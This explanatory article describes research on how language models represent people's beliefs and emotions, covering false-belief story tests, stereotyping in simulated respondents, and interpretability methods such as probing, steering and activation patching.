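# How Language Models Represent People's Beliefs, Emotions and Intentions, and How to Tell Stereotypes from Accurate Models

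## What it means for a language model to represent someone's mind

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models learn mostly from text written by people, and what people write depends on what they believe, feel and want. Researchers have therefore looked inside the models for patterns of activity that carry information about a character's beliefs, a speaker's intentions or a user's mood. In humans, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions to others, and to use these to predict their behaviour, is called theory of mind. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, separate three kinds of research that share this vocabulary: using a model to assess people, using it to simulate people, and assessing the model's own psychology. The first two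 depend on how a model represents someone else's mind. Whether the model has moods or a personality of its own is a separate question that needs different tests.

Suppose a user writes to an AI assistant, "I start a new job on Monday and I can't sleep." The model might infer a belief (the first day will be hard), an emotion (nerves) and an intention (to get some rest, or perhaps reassurance), though the message states none of these. If the assistant replies that nerves before a first day are common, and the user is nervous, the inference was correct. It is much harder to tell how the model made that inference, because a cue in the wording, a template of the situation, a stereotype of the user's group and an accurate model of this particular user could all lead to the same reply.

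### Four explanations of a correct inference

The simplest explanation is that the model relies only on surface cues, such as the fact that phrases like "can't sleep" tend to occur near words about worry. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this explanation with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. Barenholtz averaged these lists over short stories about twelve emotions, ignoring word order. A language model had written the stories under instructions never to name the emotion or use a synonym. The averages still matched 41–51% of unseen stories to the right emotion, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing.

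A template is a familiar pattern in stories or situations that yields a likely answer whether or not it fits the details. For example, a new job and trouble sleeping suggest nerves. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a well-known failure of this kind. In one standard false-belief task (a story in which a character holds a mistaken belief), a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the story to make the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the label had fooled the character.

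A stereotype is an expectation about a person based on their group membership. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) defines it more narrowly, requiring that the association also reinforce existing social hierarchies. The broader definition is more useful for judging accuracy, because an expectation can be harmless, and even right on average, but still wrong about an individual. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) shows how strongly models can stereotype when they simulate survey respondents. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, but 60–69% among simulated respondents.

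An accurate model of a person changes with evidence about that person and predicts how they differ from others. Psychologists call this evidence individuating information. An example might be the sleepless user's remark about how earlier first days went.

Since all four explanations fit the original message, the way to separate them is to alter it.

| Change to the message | Surface cue | Template | Stereotype | Accurate model |
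|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording: "Monday is day one at the new place. It's 4 a.m. and I'm looking at the ceiling." | May miss the nerves, since the telling phrase has gone | Same inference | Same inference | Same inference |
| Situation: "I start a new job on Monday and I can't sleep in any more." | Still nerves | Still nerves, if enough of the pattern remains | Stays with what the group usually feels | Drops the insomnia, and with it most of the reason to infer nerves |
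| Group: the user adds that they are a retired army officer | Changes only if the new words have emotional associations | Same inference | Shifts toward calm | Shifts a little, and hardly at all once personal evidence settles the matter |
| Personal evidence: the user adds that new jobs never bother them, but next door's baby has cried every night this week | Moves further toward distress, because of "bother" and "cried" | Same inference | Same inference | Switches to tiredness or annoyance |

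These are idealised cases, and a real model may well combine them, as people do. Lewis, Hodges and colleagues (2012), in *Reading Between the Minds*, showed 161 students interviews with 14 women who had recently had their first child. The video stopped wherever a mother had reported a particular thought, and the students guessed what it was. Their guesses scored 24.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers compared the guesses with the wrong thoughts, the average was 20.3 for another thought from the same mother and 16.5 for a thought from a different mother. Most of the students' accuracy therefore came from knowing what new mothers in general tend to think, and more stereotypical guesses were more accurate.

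A guesser can score highly while relying on a stereotype, and relying on one does not prove that the guesser is a bad judge. It matters more whether the guesser relies less on the stereotype after learning more about the specific person. Lewis and colleagues cite work on personality judgments in which people relied less on the generalised other, and more on the specific person, the longer they had known them. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, found that guessers' use of stereotypes predicted their accuracy, but their use of the person's own words predicted it more strongly. Language models show signs of a similar shift. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) compared seven models' answers when they were given only a demographic profile and when they were given dialogue. Five of the seven exaggerated the differences between groups, relative to human data, when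 given the profile, but only two did when given dialogue. All seven leaned toward the group average in both conditions.

### What happens inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Keller and Eisenmann note that one common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a list of numbers, which the model's layers revise one after another. The numbers at a given layer and token are the model's activations.

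Within each layer, components called attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes which earlier tokens are relevant and brings in some of the information from their lists. The word "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. In the Friday-night message, attention heads can bring information about the job and Monday to the word "sleep", so its activations differ from those for "sleep" in a complaint about a barking dog. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's numbers into a probability for every possible next token.

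Developers train such a model in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters, the numbers that govern its computations, so that it predicts the next token in a large collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. The resulting model will continue any document, whoever the supposed writer is. In the second stage, as *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes, developers give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforce replies that are helpful, accurate and thoughtful. This makes tracking the user more useful, since a helpful reply depends on what the user wants.

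### Why prediction rewards both mind-reading and stereotyping

Pretraining already rewards a model for tracking people's minds. Marks and colleagues use a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, not knowing that he wants it himself. A model that continues the story well has David write a lukewarm reference. To do this, it needs to track what Linda doesn't know and what David wants. Fiction is full of such cases. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the example of "Little Red Riding Hood", whose plot depends on the girl not knowing that the wolf has taken her grandmother's place.

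Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, made the argument in general form and illustrated it with a toy encyclopedia. Its authors come in three types. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has a single author, and nothing in it identifies which type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, but a network that predicts well has to work out who is probably writing. The best possible prediction has this form, with the sum running over the types of writer:

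P(next statement | text so far) = Σ P(next statement | writer, text so far) × P(writer | text so far)

Suppose that the A and B sets are the same size and do not overlap. One statement from the A set rules out a B author and makes an A author twice as likely as an O author, because O authors draw on twice as many statements. After five A statements in a row, the odds are 32 to 1 in favor of an A author over an O author. The network learns to infer the author's type because doing so lowers its prediction error, even though it never receives the type as a target.

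The same formula also produces stereotypes. When the text reveals little about a writer except a group label, the best estimate of the last term is the mix of writers in that group, and a prediction based on that mix will be more accurate than one that ignores the label. Relying on the label can go wrong in two ways. The training text may misdescribe the group. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that language transmits stereotypes, so models learn and reproduce them. The model may also keep giving weight to the label after the person has supplied better evidence. The goal of predicting real respondents cannot justify the figures in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, since an ideal predictor would reproduce the actual spread of answers within each political camp.

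### Four ways to examine a model

A behavioural test scores what the model writes, regardless of how the model produced it. For example, a researcher could send the model the altered messages from the table and compare its replies. Such tests work on any model, including those whose internals are secret, but a model could pass them without reaching its answers the way people do. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) illustrates this objection with a robot. In the mirror test, an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection, and if it touches its own forehead, researchers conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising itself. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish matching people's answers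 from matching the computation people use to reach them, and they attribute much of the dispute over theory of mind in language models to a failure to specify which is meant.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property, such as a character's belief, from a model's internal activations. Andreas trained one on the encyclopedia network's activations at the fifth token of each article, and it identified the author's type in new articles with 98% accuracy.

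Steering means changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers usually add a chosen direction, which is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the activations. The simplest case involves a single number. Andreas recounts that in 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found one neuron whose value predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. When they held that neuron at its maximum or minimum, they controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaint.

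Patching copies activations from one input into the processing of another, to find which parts cause an answer. For example, one could run the model on the original Friday-night message and on the version with the crying baby, then rerun the original, replacing its last token's activations at one layer with those from the baby version. If the reply no longer mentions nerves, those activations carry information that matters to the inference. Repeating this across layers and tokens shows where that information is. In a similar experiment, Andreas started the encyclopedia network from the average internal state for A-type articles, and it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

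### Readable, used, true

A successful probe is evidence that information can be read from a model's activations, but it doesn't establish that the model uses that information. The main evidence for use comes from steering and patching. No measurement of the model alone can establish that the information is true of the person.

Researchers can read information from a model without finding any sign that the model uses it. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) studied whether a model's representation of a source's authority affects which source it follows. The researchers derived a direction for authority from facts about states, and it also separated high from low authority almost perfectly for facts about countries. The reverse held too. Intervening with the transferred direction had an effect of at most 0.038 at any of the model's 28 layers. *Representation Without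 Control* (2026) reports a similar result for gambling choices in Gemma, an open model from Google. A probe could tell whether an earlier gain or loss was final or only on paper, but steering along the same direction did not reliably change the risks the model took.

Negative results like these are inconclusive, because a probe finds one direction that separates the examples, and the model may use the same information in another form or at another layer. Positive results can also be misleading. Barenholtz shows that a probe's success may reflect the input's vocabulary, and van Duijn and colleagues warn that a sufficiently powerful probe may learn to do the task itself. They regard causal evidence as the strongest kind but find little of it for theory of mind, partly because gathering it requires access to a model's parameters, which has confined most of the work to small models.

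A model can also use false information about a user. Suppose a user can't sleep, and the assistant's activations encode that the user is nervous. If steering the activations away from nervousness removes the soothing tone from the reply, the representation is both readable and used. But it is wrong if the user isn't nervous and is awake because of the baby next door.

### What counts as the truth about a mind

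Truth is easy to check in fiction because the author stipulates it. If Maxi leaves chocolate in the blue cupboard and is out of the room when someone moves it, Maxi still believes it is in the blue cupboard, and no later discovery about Maxi could show otherwise. Truth is also easy to check in the toy encyclopedia, because Andreas assigned every author a type.

Researchers can't stipulate what the sleepless user feels, so they have to rely on self-report, behaviour or observers' judgments, all of which are imperfect. Self-report is the usual standard. In the study of new mothers, each woman watched her own interview immediately afterwards and wrote down the thoughts and feelings she remembered having. This method depends on memory, candour and self-insight, and people sometimes lack self-insight. Van Duijn and colleagues describe classic experiments in which participants confidently gave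 reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Behavioural evidence doesn't depend on candour, but it often fits several explanations. Someone who sleeps badly and arrives on time on Monday may have been dreading the day, excited about it or kept awake by noise.

Observers may hold the same stereotypes as the model. If annotators label the Friday-night message "anxious" and the model agrees, this may show only that both have absorbed the same expectations about new jobs. Observers can also be inaccurate. Even with video and sound, the students in Lewis and colleagues' study scored less than a quarter of the possible marks when compared with the mothers' own reports.

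## False-belief stories and the templates behind correct answers

Fiction is the cleanest place to check whether a language model tracks beliefs, because the author decides what is true in the story. Psychologists devised the best-known test stories for young children, who develop a theory of mind between about four and six years old, as Keller and Eisenmann note. Training data probably includes many such stories, so a model may answer correctly by following a template.

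### Two stories and the errors they catch

In an unexpected-transfer story, an object moves while a character is away. For example, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes home, not knowing that the cat was moved, and the question is where he will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because John last saw the cat there. Anyone who answers based on where the cat actually is will wrongly say the box.

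In a mislabelled-container story, such as the one about the popcorn labelled "chocolate", the false belief comes from misleading evidence. Sam finds a bag she has never seen before, can't see inside it, and reads the label. She should now believe that the bag contains chocolate, and anyone who answers "popcorn" has confused their own knowledge with hers. In a harder version, Sam is delighted to have found the bag, and the question is what she loves eating. The answer is again chocolate, but it requires an extra inference from what Sam believes to what she wants.

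A reader can answer either story correctly without considering what the character saw, by following a template such as always picking the original location or always trusting the label. To detect this, a researcher needs a matching story in which the character knows the truth, for example because John watches Mark move the cat. The right answer is then the box, but a reader who always picks the original location will still answer the basket.

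### The dispute over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved tasks like these about as well as nine-year-old children. For the version published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. Of the 11 models Kosinski tested, GPT-4 did best, solving 75% of the tasks. Hu and colleagues describe this as level with six-year-olds.

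In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) challenged the early claim by making eight small changes to the two stories above. Like Kosinski, Ullman gave the model an unfinished sentence, such as "She believes that the bag is full of", and measured the probability of each ending. With the original stories, GPT-3.5 had given the right ending a probability of at least 98% when the sentence was directly about a character's belief. Each change made that ending wrong, but GPT-3.5 still gave it a higher probability than the correct one.

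Three years later, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, because Ullman's might have been in newer models' training data. They tested four reasoning models (GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini), which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each story had two questions, so the four models gave eight answers for each change. An answer earned full marks only if its reasoning was also sound.

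| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's probability for the wrong answer, 2023 | Reasoning models' answers with full marks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 7 of 8 |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 6 of 8 |
| A friend Sam believes has told her to ignore the label | 97% | 7 of 8 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 6 of 8 |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 0 of 8 |
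| The cat sits on the containers instead of in them | 97% | 0 of 8 |
| Mark phones John about the move, and John believes him | 97% | 8 of 8 |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | No score |

Most of the old failures have disappeared. Part of the improvement seems to come from written reasoning, because Claude's average score on these stories fell from 0.71 to 0.50 when the researchers turned that reasoning off. All four models date from 2025, and stronger models may since have improved on the two scores of zero.

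Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the forty tasks, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). Ullman had argued that a few failures can outweigh many successes. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers, and it would be odd to call it 99% accurate at multiplying. Natalie Shapira and colleagues then applied Ullman's changes to Kosinski's stories more systematically. When the containers were transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered correctly only 18.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two contents.

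James Strachan and colleagues (2024) got a more favourable result when they compared GPT-4 with people on a wide range of established tests. As Keller and Eisenmann recount, GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony, but the tests were probably in its training data. GPT-4 also did well on false beliefs in *ToMBench* (2024), a benchmark with newly written questions, where it outscored people. Across all the abilities tested, it scored about 11 points lower than people (75.3% against 86.1%). The new wording rules out memorised sentences, but the stories keep the same plot, in which one person moves something and another doesn't know. *ToMBench* suggests that this plot is the likely reason for the high scores.

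### When the model misreads the scene

A model can fail an altered story for reasons other than using a template. Ullman conceded that some failures might reflect a poor grasp of the physical scene. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) tested this by spelling out one missing inference at a time. In one of its 14 scenarios, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating.

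GPT-4 got about 20% of these right, and calling the container "see-through" made no difference. Adding that Anna looks at the container raised the score to 40%. Adding that she also recognises what is inside raised it to 90%. When Anna instead recognised what the label said, GPT-4 scored only 27%, so the length of the extra sentence can't explain the gain. GPT-3.5 never scored much above chance.

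This is good evidence that GPT-4 was missing the step from looking to recognising. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 could reason about beliefs, because once the text states that Anna recognises the ice cream, little is left to infer. Misreading the scene also can't explain every row of the table. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so inferring that he thinks it is there doesn't require picturing the room.

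The two changes that the reasoning models failed on do involve the scene. In one of the new stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. De Haan and colleagues expect the answer "suitcase" because the flower is in plain view, and they suggest that the models fail because this is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. In its reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would go to the chest, which looks very much like following a template. But the expected answer is debatable, because the new story leaves out a sentence from Ullman's version in which the character looks around the room. Without that sentence, Adu might well go to the chest before noticing the suitcase.

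Models sometimes change their answers for trivial reasons. Ullman found that typing two spaces instead of one before "Sam finds the bag" switched GPT-3.5's answer about what Sam loves eating from popcorn to chocolate. A failure supports the template explanation only if the template predicts that particular wrong answer and the failure recurs across many stories.

### True beliefs as a control

The most direct check is to mix in stories whose characters know the truth. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores from ParaphrasedToMi, a benchmark with separate results for the two kinds of story. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o did better on true-belief questions, with 80.5% correct, than on false-belief ones, with 38.5%. The models' averages, 68% for o1-preview and 59.5% for GPT-4o,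 don't show these differences. A model that always answered that the character would look in the original location would score 100% on false-belief questions and 0% on true-belief ones, and o1-preview is closer to that pattern than its average suggests.

A perfect score on false beliefs alone is therefore hard to interpret. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a test of OpenAI models on a container task that psychologists Birch and Bloom used with people in 2007. GPT-5 assigned roughly 100% probability to the container that matched the character's belief and 0% to the one that held the object, while GPT-4o's answers varied with the condition. GPT-5 was clearly not just choosing the object's actual location. But the same container was correct in all three conditions, so answering from a template would have worked equally well.

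Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, built the control into the whole design. They used 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, 192 passages in all. In one scenario David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either in his absence or in his presence. The versions also vary the order in which the two places come up, and whether the last sentence begins "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". For each passage the researchers computed

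log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge)

This should be positive if David was out and negative if he was there. Always naming the garage would score 50%.

They tested 41 models with downloadable parameters. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and only 14 models responded reliably to whether David had seen the move. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, though the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 had the best score, 74.5%, ahead of the 32-billion-parameter version. The 613 people in the comparison, who each read one passage, were right 82.7% of the time.

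Trott and colleagues also tested how much of people's behaviour could come from patterns in language, the only thing these models had to learn from. The best model's log odds accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage. But for all 41 models, even after the researchers controlled for the model's log odds, whether David had seen the move still helped predict people's answers. No model was as sensitive to David's knowledge as people were. Patterns in language, at least as these models have learned them, therefore explain some of the human effect but leave much of it unexplained. The sample excluded the strongest proprietary models, so these results don't set an upper limit on what a model can score.

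The human results are also a reason not to read too much into the models' fragility. People got about one passage in six wrong, and wording affected their answers too. They were more likely to name the original location with "thinks" than with "goes to get", and this effect was about as large in people as in the average model. Writers often use "thinks" when the thought may be mistaken, so the word is a real cue, which both people and models seem to have learned.

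*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) used the same 192 passages to ask OLMo 2 13B about the character who moved the object, as in the last row of the table. The model could generally report where the object started, where it ended up and who moved it. Yet when asked what the mover "thinks", it favoured the original location, and more strongly if the other character held a false belief. The model probably didn't misread the scene, since it had the locations right. The word "thinks" and a character's absence seem to be enough to produce a false-belief answer, whoever the question is about.

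Correct answers could also come from something other than a template or a theory of mind. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) traces part of models' success to a general mechanism for detecting mismatches, which also responds to out-of-date photographs.

### Searching for stories that a model fails

Hand-written changes cover only what a researcher thinks of. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) automated the search with a system called ExploreToM. A language model first proposes a setting, with characters, rooms, objects and containers. A program then builds plots from a fixed list of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact in private. Coded rules specify how each action changes the world and each character's beliefs. If Beth salts an apple while Diane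 watches in secret, the program records that Diane knows about the salt and that Beth is unaware that Diane knows. The program generates questions and answers from these records without using a language model. A human check of 100 answers found 99% agreement.

To find difficult plots, ExploreToM uses a standard search method called A*. It extends unfinished plots by three actions at a time and gives priority to those with the lowest value of

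f = g + h

Here g is the tested model's accuracy on questions about the plot so far, and h estimates how unlikely the finished plot is to meet the researchers' requirements, such as a set number of characters. The search therefore abandons plots on which the model answers accurately and extends those on which it makes mistakes.

GPT-4o's accuracy on these stories fell as low as 9%, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B fell as low as 0%. Those were the worst results from 18 combinations of actions and conditions; GPT-4o scored 77% in its best combination. On random samples of 1,000 questions from stories selected to make each model fail, GPT-4o answered 61% correctly and Llama 57%. Both models date from 2024. The scores show how badly they could fail but don't measure how often they would fail on ordinary stories.

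Many of the errors had little to do with representing beliefs. About half the questions had the same answer whichever character they concerned, so a model could answer them by following events. GPT-4o did worse on these (37%) than on questions where the characters' beliefs differed (58%). Sclar and colleagues also assembled plots at random and found that in at least 78% of them the characters never disagreed. If ordinary text is similar, a model that simply reports the facts will usually be right about what people believe, and training will do little to make it learn to track beliefs separately.

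Special training can raise a model's score on one benchmark without raising it on another. After training on ExploreToM stories, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 68% to 95% on ToMi, an older set of false-belief stories, but stayed near zero on FANToM, which uses long conversations that some of the speakers partly miss. *OSCToM* (2026) reports 76% on FANToM for another 8-billion-parameter model, trained on generated stories in which beliefs conflict. A high score means less if the model has trained on similar material.

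### Right answers with wrong beliefs

A single question tests only one of the beliefs in a story. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks models to write out who believes what in 895 stories from *ToMBench*. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but wrongly record that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see the move, so he should assume Alice also thinks the ball is in the box.

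The researchers scored each list with F1, a measure that rises when a list covers more of the beliefs in a reference list and falls when it adds others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best list score, 61.6 out of 100, and answered 80.7% of the ordinary questions correctly. Gemma-3 27B, a smaller Google model, came second on the lists and last on the questions, with 54%. Models recorded plain facts more reliably than the beliefs of particular characters. In some stories, a model answered every question correctly but credited a character with knowledge of an event that happened in the character's absence, a combination that answering from a template would produce.

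The absolute scores deserve little weight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5 judged whether a model's entries matched them. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama-3.3 70B as the judge raised scores by 14 to 19 points but barely changed the ranking. A model could also track a belief well enough to use it and still leave it off its written list.

### Adapting to a partner

In all these tests, the model reads about people without interacting with them. Matthew Riemer and colleagues object that such benchmarks measure only "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, and not "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt to a particular partner during an interaction. For example, a model might predict that its opponent in rock-paper-scissors will play rock again and still fail to play paper.

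*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of adaptation in people and models with two repeated games. ("Mentalization" means inferring what others believe and intend.) In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adjusted to the player's expectations over 150 rounds. GPT-5 earned 26.6 points a round, about as much as the 67 human players. The older GPT-4.1 earned 18.5, but when prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, it earned 27.8, also level with people. In rock-paper-scissors, against algorithms that reasoned at three different depths, GPT-5 adjusted its own depth to the opponent and outperformed the 184 people who played.

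Riemer and colleagues' objection therefore still applies to the stories, but at least one model has now done well on the sort of test they ask for. However, the opponents were simple programs, and a good score in a game can mislead as easily as a correct answer to a story. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict first raised its earnings from 14.2 to 22.4 points a round, even though its predictions were less accurate than chance. DeepSeek's model also earned more, with predictions no better than chance.

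## How models compute what a character believes

A model can answer a false-belief question correctly by following a template, so researchers have also looked for the computation behind the answer. The earliest studies tested whether a probe could read a character's belief from a model's activations. Later studies traced, layer by layer, how the model selects the information it uses.

### Reading a belief that differs from the facts

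*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) found that linear probes, which take a weighted sum of a model's activations, could predict both what a character believes and what is true. The stories came from BigToM, a collection built from templates. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The model reads the story and then a statement about what the pitcher contains. One probe predicts whether the statement is true, and another predicts whether Noor believes it. If Noor missed the swap, the two correct answers differ, so a probe that tracks only the facts will get her belief wrong.

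Zhu and colleagues also shifted the activations, which greatly changed the models' accuracy on theory-of-mind questions. This was early evidence that the models use the information they encode. The "self" in the paper's title is misleading because it refers to an all-knowing reader of the story, whose beliefs match the facts.

### Has the probe memorised its examples?

A probe on a large model has thousands of adjustable numbers, up to 16,385 in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024). With that many, it could fit accidental features of its examples and learn nothing about beliefs. To check for this, the researchers run a control task in which they shuffle the labels, so that stories are labelled "Noor believes this" at random. Nothing in a story can predict a random label, so a probe that still scores well must have memorised which label goes with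 which example. Its success with the real labels would then be weak evidence that the model represents beliefs.

Bortoletto and colleagues ran this control on 12 models from two families, Llama-2 and Pythia, and the probes scored no better than chance on the shuffled labels. The Pythia probes did so poorly on the real labels, however, that the comparison means little for that family. The researchers also compressed the activations to as few as two numbers, which leaves a probe much less room to memorise, and the probes generally kept most of their accuracy on a reduced set. Shuffling also breaks any link between the labels and the wording of the stories, so the shuffled-label control can't rule out that a probe relies on a verbal cue, and a text baseline is needed to test for that.

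Facts were much easier to read than beliefs. Even the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, gave 95% accuracy on the facts, and larger models came close to 100%. For the character's belief, accuracy was about 80% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and about 60% in a Pythia model of similar size, which was trained on far less text. Facts were readable from the first layers, while beliefs became readable only in the middle ones. Fine-tuning, the second of the two training stages, raised accuracy on beliefs by up to 29 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 but made little difference at 70 billion parameters.

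The readings of belief were sensitive to wording, much like the models' answers to altered stories. Accuracy fell when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement or added an irrelevant statement from another story. It even tended to fall when they specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, which should have helped. Accuracy rose when they stated the character's initial belief outright. Accuracy on the facts stayed at around 95% or higher throughout.

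Steering produced large gains. The researchers computed a direction from pairs of right and wrong answers to the same story:

direction = average of [activations(story, right answer) − activations(story, wrong answer)]

They then added this direction while the model was answering. In a Llama-2 chat model with 13 billion parameters, the share of stories answered correctly in both the true-belief and false-belief versions rose from 47% to 91%. On a harder BigToM task that they had not used to compute the direction, the score rose from 31% to 87%. Bortoletto and colleagues interpret the direction as taking another agent's perspective. But it also improved scores on control stories in which the event changed nothing, such as one where a musician starts to play while Noor makes the coffee, so part of its effect may be to make correct answers more likely in general.

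### Matching a person to what they know

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model gets from a very simple story to a character's belief, which neither probing nor steering can explain. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what Bob believes the bottle contains and is instructed to answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container.

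The model processes the story before it reaches the question, so it can't prepare the one fact it will need. Instead it uses what the researchers call a lookback. It makes two copies of a short reference, like the two halves of a cloakroom ticket. One stays next to the stored information, and the other moves to a later token. When an attention head matches the two copies, it brings the stored information forward.

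The references are ordering IDs, patterns that mark whether something was the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink. Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, does the computation as follows.

| Layers | Token | What the activations carry |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Bob" and "bottle" in the story | "First character" and "first object" |
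| 33–38 | "beer" | Both of those IDs, together with "first drink" |
| By 34 | The last token before the answer | Copies of the IDs for Bob and the bottle, taken from the question |
| 34–52 | The last token | "First drink", retrieved by matching the IDs for Bob and the bottle |
| After 56 | The last token | "Beer", retrieved by matching "first drink" |

The best evidence for this account is a patching experiment with an otherwise puzzling result. If the question is about Carla's cup, the right answer is coffee, the second drink in the story. The researchers wrote another story that uses different drinks and introduces Carla and the cup first, so her cup holds tea, the first drink. They then copied the last token's activations from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. When they copied them between layers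 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story.

Beer is the wrong answer for both stories. It makes sense only if the copied activations encoded "first drink" and the model then looked up that drink in the original story. Recalling a memorised answer would not explain it.

The model uses another lookback to account for what the characters can see. Prakash and colleagues added to the story, "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." When the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, this changes the right answer from "unknown" to "coffee". The model creates a reference for the sentence about what Bob can see, keeps one copy there and sends another to the question's tokens. Between about layers 24 and 31, it matches the copies and retrieves information about the person Bob can see. The researchers suspect that this information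 is Carla's ordering ID, which would let the model look up Carla's cup when the question is about Bob. They can't confirm this with stories that have only two characters.

Patching provides evidence for the matching step. The researchers took activations from a story in which the character could see and copied them into one in which the character couldn't. Copying only the visibility sentence worked up to layer 23, and copying only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those layers, the researchers had to copy both, as one would expect if a match requires information from both sets of tokens.

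The larger Llama-3.1-405B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B use the same method. These three were the only models of the 15 to score above 80% both with and without the visibility sentences. With three characters instead of two, all three models still succeeded when nobody could see anyone else, but none reliably solved the version with visibility.

These stories require less understanding of belief than the word "believes" suggests. Each container is filled only once, so a character either knows what is in it or doesn't, and nobody holds a false belief. Without the visibility sentences, asking what Bob believes the bottle contains is equivalent to asking what Bob put in it. To check the method on false beliefs, the researchers ran some of their experiments on BigToM. Llama-3-70B showed similar steps in similar layers but encoded the information in different directions, so it seems to reuse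 a procedure across the two sets of stories without encoding beliefs the same way in both.

### One slot for the colour, one switch for the question

A model also has to distinguish a false belief from the truth. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied this with a minimal example: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The two colours appear in random order, so a model can't succeed by always repeating the latest one.

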